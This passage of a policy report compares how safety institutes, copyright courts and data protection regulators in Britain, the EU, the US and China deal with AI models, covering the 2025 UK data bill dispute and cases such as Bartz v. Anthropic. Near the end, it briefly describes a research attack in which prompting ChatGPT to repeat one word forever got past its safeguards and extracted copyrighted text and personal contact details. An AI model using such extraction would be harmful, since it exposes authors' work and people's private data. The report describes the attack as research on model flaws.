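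China also shows how a government with the power to block AI models can use it for censorship. An Australian law could reduce that danger by limiting the regulator to serious harms, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and by letting companies challenge its decisions in court. The Australian government's November announcement did not define the serious risks that companies would have to manage, so parliament will have to look closely at the bill's definition.

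## Copyright and personal data: who examines what in the same model

AI safety institutes test how a finished model behaves, not whether its developer had the right to use the books and personal information it was trained on. Courts settle most disputes over copying, and data protection regulators deal with personal information. Because politicians often treat all of these issues as one subject, AI regulation, a fight over copyright in Britain in 2025 helped to delay a bill on safety testing.

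### How the subjects differ

| | Safety testing | Copyright | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the model help with an attack, or act in ways nobody wants? | Did the developer copy works lawfully, and does the model reproduce them? | Did the developer have a legal ground for using personal data, and can people have it corrected or erased? |
| Harm | Death, injury or disruption, possibly on a large scale | Lost sales and licence fees | Loss of privacy, or false statements about somebody |
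| Evidence | Tests of the finished model | Records of what the developer copied, and the model's answers | The developer's records and legal reasons, and the model's answers |
| People affected | Anyone, including people who never use AI | Authors, artists and publishers | The people the data describes |
| Usual remedy | Better safeguards, or a later or smaller release | Money, or an order to stop copying | Correction, erasure, an order to stop using the data, or a fine |

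A developer can often reduce a safety problem with a better filter, because the concern is what might happen in the future. A copyright problem may come from something the developer did years before the launch, such as downloading a million pirated books, and a filter does not undo that copying. Paying the authors can settle the copyright problem, but it does not make the model any less capable of hacking.

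Problems with personal data are harder to fix. A model has no single entry for a person that the developer can delete, because what it learned about her is spread over billions of numbers. The developer can block answers that mention her or retrain the model without her data, but retraining a frontier model is very expensive. A magazine can license the copyright in its articles to an AI company, but it cannot waive the privacy rights of the people in them.

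### One model in Britain, Europe and the United States

Suppose a Californian company trains a model in the United States on a million pirated books and 50 million profiles scraped from a social network. It sells the model as a chatbot in Britain, the EU and the United States. A novelist finds that the chatbot can recite pages of her latest book. A nurse finds that it gives out his home address and falsely says a hospital fired him. A tester finds that it can guide a beginner through an attack on a hospital's network.

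| | United Kingdom | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The books | The courts can award damages and forbid further copying | National courts can do the same, and the AI Office supervises the company's copyright policy | Federal courts can award up to $150,000 per work |
| The profiles | The data protection regulator can demand information, order changes and fine | National data protection authorities have similar powers | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can act, but there is no general federal privacy law |
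| The help for attackers | AISI can test by agreement and advise | The AI Office can compel access, and the Commission can restrict the model or fine the company | The US centre can test by agreement and advise |

The novelist has a problem in Britain because the company copied her book in America. Lewis Silkin's *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that training a model in Britain without permission probably infringes copyright, but that most large developers train elsewhere. It is uncertain whether bringing the finished model into Britain also infringes copyright.

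In the main case on this, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator. In November 2025 the High Court rejected the argument that the generator was itself an illegal copy, because it did not store Getty's pictures. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that Getty had dropped many of its most interesting claims at trial. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal a year later, and Lewis Silkin does not expect a ruling until 2027. The novelist may do better with a claim about the pages the chatbot recites to readers in Britain.

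The nurse can complain to the data protection regulator, which has most of the powers that MPs would like some public body to have over frontier models. It can demand documents, inspect how a company handles data, order it to stop using the data, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These rules also cover foreign companies that offer services to people in Britain. But the regulator has no reason to test whether the chatbot can hack into a hospital's computer systems. AISI would test that, and would leave the use of the books and the nurse's address to other bodies. AISI studies the most dangerous of these problems, but it can only ask companies to cooperate.

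In the EU, the AI Office would deal with the copyright policy and the hacking, but the novelist would have to sue in a national court for compensation. A week after the Getty judgment, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics and that this counted as copying. The nurse would go to his national data protection authority. In 2023, months before the first safety institute existed, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. In December 2024, the European data protection authorities agreed that one of them could order a company to erase a model in a serious case.

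The novelist's prospects are probably best in the United States, where a developer has paid $1.5 billion over pirated books. The nurse has fewer options there. Some states let residents demand that a company delete their data, but California's law largely exempts information that people have made public. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in 2021 it made a photo app delete the face recognition models it had built from customers' pictures. But that company had misled its customers, while a company that scrapes public profiles may not have promised anyone anything. The US centre would look only at the hacking.

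### The fight over the British data bill

British law lets people copy works without permission for text and data mining (computer analysis) only if the research is non-commercial. In December 2024 the government consulted the public on four options: leaving the law alone, requiring a licence in every case, allowing data mining generally, or allowing it unless the copyright owner opted out. Ministers preferred the opt-out, combined with some transparency about what companies used.

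The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 11,520 responses, most of them from the creative industries and other rights holders. Of those who used the online survey, 88% wanted licences in all cases and 3% chose the opt-out the government preferred, according to News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training* (2026). Many responses repeated campaigners' template letters, so these figures are a poor guide to public opinion, but they did show ministers how few people would defend the opt-out. Even some AI companies disliked it, because they thought other countries' rules were looser.

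The consultation closed in February 2025, while parliament was debating the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Most of the bill dealt with sharing customer data, digital identity and changes to data protection law. Beeban Kidron, an independent peer and film director, proposed an amendment requiring AI companies to disclose the copyrighted works they had trained on. The Lords backed versions of the amendment several times, once by 272 votes to 125, and the Commons kept removing it. Ministers argued that copyright needed a complete policy of its own. The peers replied that authors could not enforce their existing rights without knowing who had copied their work.

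Hockley (2025), in *UK delays AI bill at pivotal moment as High Court hears Getty*, reported that on 9 June the Lords were preparing to vote on disclosure again. They gave way that week, and the bill became law on 19 June without the disclosure duty. Instead, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to publish a progress statement within six months, and an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine. Matheson (2025), an Irish law firm, thought the government had "kicked the can down the road". Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, describes the copyright report as part of a compromise over transparency.

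#### What the reports changed

The report came out on 18 March 2026, the last day of the nine-month period described in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (Wilkins, 2026). In it the government dropped its preference for the opt-out and promised not to change copyright law until it was confident that a reform would work. It had little good evidence, for instance, on whether looser rules would bring AI investment to Britain. It offered to develop best practice on disclosing training data, and said it would consider a body to oversee disclosure only if parliament first made rules for that body to enforce. The government gave AISI no role in any of this.

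Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords communications committee, wrote in May that best practice would not "promote licensing, drive compliance or enable robust enforcement". In August, the government was still considering a legal duty to disclose when it answered a petition by Edward Phelan that had more than 10,000 signatures (Phelan, in *Protect creators' rights*).

By October it was unclear which minister led on AI and copyright. Narayan was responsible for AI and Chris McDonald for intellectual property. In the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026), the MP Caroline Dinenage asked the creative industries minister who was in charge. She also asked about a consultation on digital replicas of performers, which the government had planned for the summer. In December, News Anyway reported that ministers had still not ruled out letting companies mine works for commercial AI.

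Delay benefits developers more than authors, because training continues abroad. But a hasty law might not have helped authors much. A British law requiring developers to license works for training would not apply to a data centre in Texas, and it could drive away the few companies that train models in Britain.

#### Did copyright delay the safety bill?

Copyright contributed to the delay of the government's AI bill, but it was not the first cause and does not fully explain the delay. The government had planned a short bill requiring AI companies to submit their models to AISI for testing. Early in 2025 ministers postponed it until the summer. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributed the postponement to fear of a backlash from the new Trump administration and did not mention copyright.

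In June, while the data bill was stuck between the two houses, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, dropped the short AI bill in favour of a "comprehensive" one on both safety and copyright, to follow in the next parliamentary session. TechMarketView (2025), a research firm, put the delay at a year or more. A rule that companies must let AISI test their models now had to wait until ministers, musicians and technology firms agreed about training data. Kyle may have had little choice, because peers had just spent months attaching copyright clauses to the data bill, which was not about copyright, and would presumably have tried the same with a short bill on AI.

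The copyright dispute does not explain why there was still no bill at the end of 2026. Ministers could have returned to the short bill at any time. By February 2026 Narayan was defending voluntary testing on its merits, and by November Burnham wanted an international agreement first. AISI's statutory footing, which the government had promised separately in January 2025, has even less to do with copyright, because a clause establishing AISI in law would not have affected authors.

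### Two subjects in one EU office

The EU adopted its main rule on text and data mining in 2019, before chatbots were popular. Under the rule, anyone with lawful access to a work may mine it for any purpose, unless the owner has reserved the right. The rule does not cover pirated books, because the developer has no lawful access to them. Britain's opt-out proposal was similar to the EU rule.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer's copyright policy has to cover how it recognises opt-outs. The developer also has to summarise its training data on a form from the AI Office, listing the names of large public datasets and the websites it scraped the most, normally the top 10%. A newspaper could find its website on the list, but a novelist would have to guess from the dataset names whether her book was used.

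The Code of Practice has a chapter on how to comply with the copyright rules. A company that signs it promises to:

- keep its copyright policy up to date and make somebody responsible for it;
- respect paywalls, and avoid websites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent pirates;
- obey robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which parts of a website they may not copy;
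- take steps to stop its models from producing infringing copies;
- give copyright owners a contact point and deal with their complaints.

The promise about outputs resembles a safety measure, since a filter that stops a model from reproducing novels works much like one that stops it from giving instructions for making toxins. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it made none of these promises.

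The AI Office checks whether a company has a proper copyright policy and an honest summary of its training data, but not whether it had permission for each work. This is sensible, because a training set can contain billions of items and courts are better at deciding who owns what. Under the Act's preamble, developers should also follow the copyright rules wherever they trained the model. That would stop companies from avoiding the rules by training abroad and selling in Britain, but a preamble is not binding in the way an article is, and a developer could challenge it.

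The Office's requests for information in August 2026 covered both copyright and safety. Because one office handles both, a company cannot easily describe its training data one way to the copyright officials and another way to the safety testers. But the copyright duties cover many more models than the safety duties, and rights holders have lawyers who will complain if the Office neglects copyright, so its small safety staff could lose a lot of time to copyright work.

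### The American courts and Copyright Office

The United States has no special copyright rule for AI training, and developers rely on the fair use exception. To decide whether it applies, judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. In AI cases, the two sides argue mostly about whether training serves a new purpose, which judges call "transformative", and whether it costs the copyright owner money.

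The US Copyright Office registers works and advises Congress, but it cannot punish a developer. It released an advance version of its report on AI training in May 2025. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), the Office concluded that only some training is fair use. It considered non-commercial research that does not reproduce works probably fair, and copying pirated works to make competing content probably unfair. It also thought it was too early for the government to intervene in the market for licences. Trump dismissed the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report appeared, and she challenged it in court.

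#### Anthropic and Meta

Two judges in California ruled on chatbots in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, William Alsup found that training Claude on books was fair use, and compared it to the way people read books and later write something new. But Anthropic had also saved more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library", including some it might never use for training, and Alsup ruled that this was not fair use. *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), by the law firm Sher Tremonte, notes that he did not decide whether a company may pirate a book purely to train a model.

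Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 books, or about $3,000 each before costs. Damages at trial could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have since appealed.

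The largest known copyright settlement in American history requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not its models. When one author asked for the models to be deleted, the judge replied that this went beyond the settlement. Anthropic had stated that no model it sold had been trained on the pirated collections in question. Authors can still sue over what Claude writes. The settlement therefore did not change what Claude can do, including any capabilities that might concern a safety institute.

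In the other case, Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors had not shown that its models would flood the market for their books. He warned that authors with better evidence might win. A chatbot that writes a thousand thrillers a day could reduce a thriller writer's sales without copying any of her sentences, and Chhabria thought that could count as market harm.

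#### The first appeal ruling

On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that it was not fair use for ROSS Intelligence to train a legal search tool on short summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, the Thomson Reuters service that the tool was built to compete with. The tool, an older kind of AI, served the same purpose as Westlaw, and ROSS could have trained it on the decisions themselves, which are free. National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* stresses that the tool could not write new text and that the court left the question of generative AI open.

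The ruling also counted harm to a growing market for licensing the summaries as training data. The two California judges had refused to count such losses. Chhabria thought the argument was circular, since an author loses a licence fee only if the developer needed a licence. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) suggests reconciling the rulings by counting lost fees only if the court has already decided that the training was not transformative.

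#### OpenAI and the government

The biggest pending case combines 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including one by The New York Times. On 4 September, OpenAI asked the court to rule that training on news articles is fair use, but the court had not ruled by early November. *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (Weld, 2026) reports that on 4 December an appeals court revived two media companies' separate claims that OpenAI stripped copyright information from their articles.

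The US Justice Department has sided with OpenAI in the New York Times copyright case. Its brief of 1 September called training "extraordinarily" transformative and argued that a ruling against it could harm science and national security, according to The Straits Times' *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case*. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, law professor Sag (2026) notes that the department kept training separate from any answers that infringe copyright. The brief does not bind the judge. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told officials from other G20 countries that they should adopt fair use too. His department houses the US centre, so he was responsible for testing models for dangers while also promoting the freedom to build them.

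The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, fears a sweeping copyright ruling for either side. If developers need permission for everything, only the richest could afford to train a model. But publishers may lock away their articles if no permission is required, and Wikipedia's volunteers would then lose sources (Wikimedia Foundation's *Why Wikimedia Is Speaking Up in a Major AI Copyright Case* (2026)).

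### China's training data rules

China's internet regulator examines a chatbot's training data and its answers in the same review. The 2023 interim measures require developers to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. Under the technical standard that followed, developers were to sample each source before using it and reject any with more than 5% illegal or harmful content. Much of that content is political, so the rule protects the state at least as much as it protects authors.

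Copyright owners can still go to court. In February 2024 a court in Guangzhou ordered an AI company to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) because its service had generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero.

### Where the subjects meet

Developers can make a model safer by leaving dangerous texts out of its training data. In 2025 researchers from AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, tried this with small open-weight models by removing material relevant to biological weapons. The models still lacked the missing knowledge after long attempts to train them on it, and their other abilities hardly declined. This method is especially useful for open-weight models, whose other safeguards are easy to remove. But the models could still use dangerous information that somebody pasted into a question.

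To filter dangerous material out of its training data, a company has to know what the data contains, which authors and data protection regulators also want to know. But each would sort the same documents differently. A safety filter would remove a dangerous virology paper even if it was properly licensed, and would keep a harmless romance novel even if it was pirated. Authors' interests can also conflict with safety. Authors benefit from a detailed public list of training data, but a public list of the papers that a company removed as too dangerous would show terrorists what to read.

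In 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began to produce other text, some of it copied exactly from its training data. For about $200 they extracted more than 10,000 such passages. The prompt got round the developer's safeguards and exposed both copyrighted text and personal data, including people's contact details. An institute's red team could find such a flaw while looking for something else, and it would be odd if the team could report it only to the developer.

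Access to records is a problem in all these areas. AISI lacked records when it investigated Mythos 5. In July 2026 The New York Times and other media organisations accused OpenAI of withholding evidence, which the company denied. TheWrap's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Fight* quotes OpenAI's promise to keep defending its users' privacy. The evidence in a copyright case can itself be a data protection problem. The newspapers wanted to search ChatGPT conversations for copied articles, and the court eventually ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with the names removed.

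### Should one body examine all of it?

A single body could ask a developer for its training records once, whereas separate bodies might each ask for them in a different format. It could also share experts, since someone who can make a model reproduce a novel can probably also make it reveal a person's address. Famous musicians and novelists get more attention than people concerned about AI's cyber risks, so a bill that addressed both groups' concerns might attract more support than one about safety alone.

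Britain's experience in 2025 counts heavily against that last argument. Putting the subjects in one bill meant that safety testing faced opposition from everyone who opposed copyright reform, and it produced no law on testing. Few people object in principle to checking whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, but authors and AI companies disagree about who should get billions of pounds.

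A copyright dispute is also usually between two private parties, and a court can settle it years later with money, whereas testing a model for help with weapons is urgent and much of it is secret. If AISI also had to collect evidence for authors, developers might tell it less about dangerous models. A joint body with legal powers, like the EU AI Office, faces less of this risk, but it still has to divide its staff between copyright and safety.

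Separate bodies would be better at these jobs, provided they can share what they find. An AISI tester who finds that a chatbot gives out addresses should be able to tell the data protection regulator, and a regulator who finds instructions for a toxin should know whom to tell. Parliament could also require developers to keep records of their training data for some years, and let a court, the data protection regulator and AISI each demand the part it needs. It could do this without first deciding whether authors should be paid.
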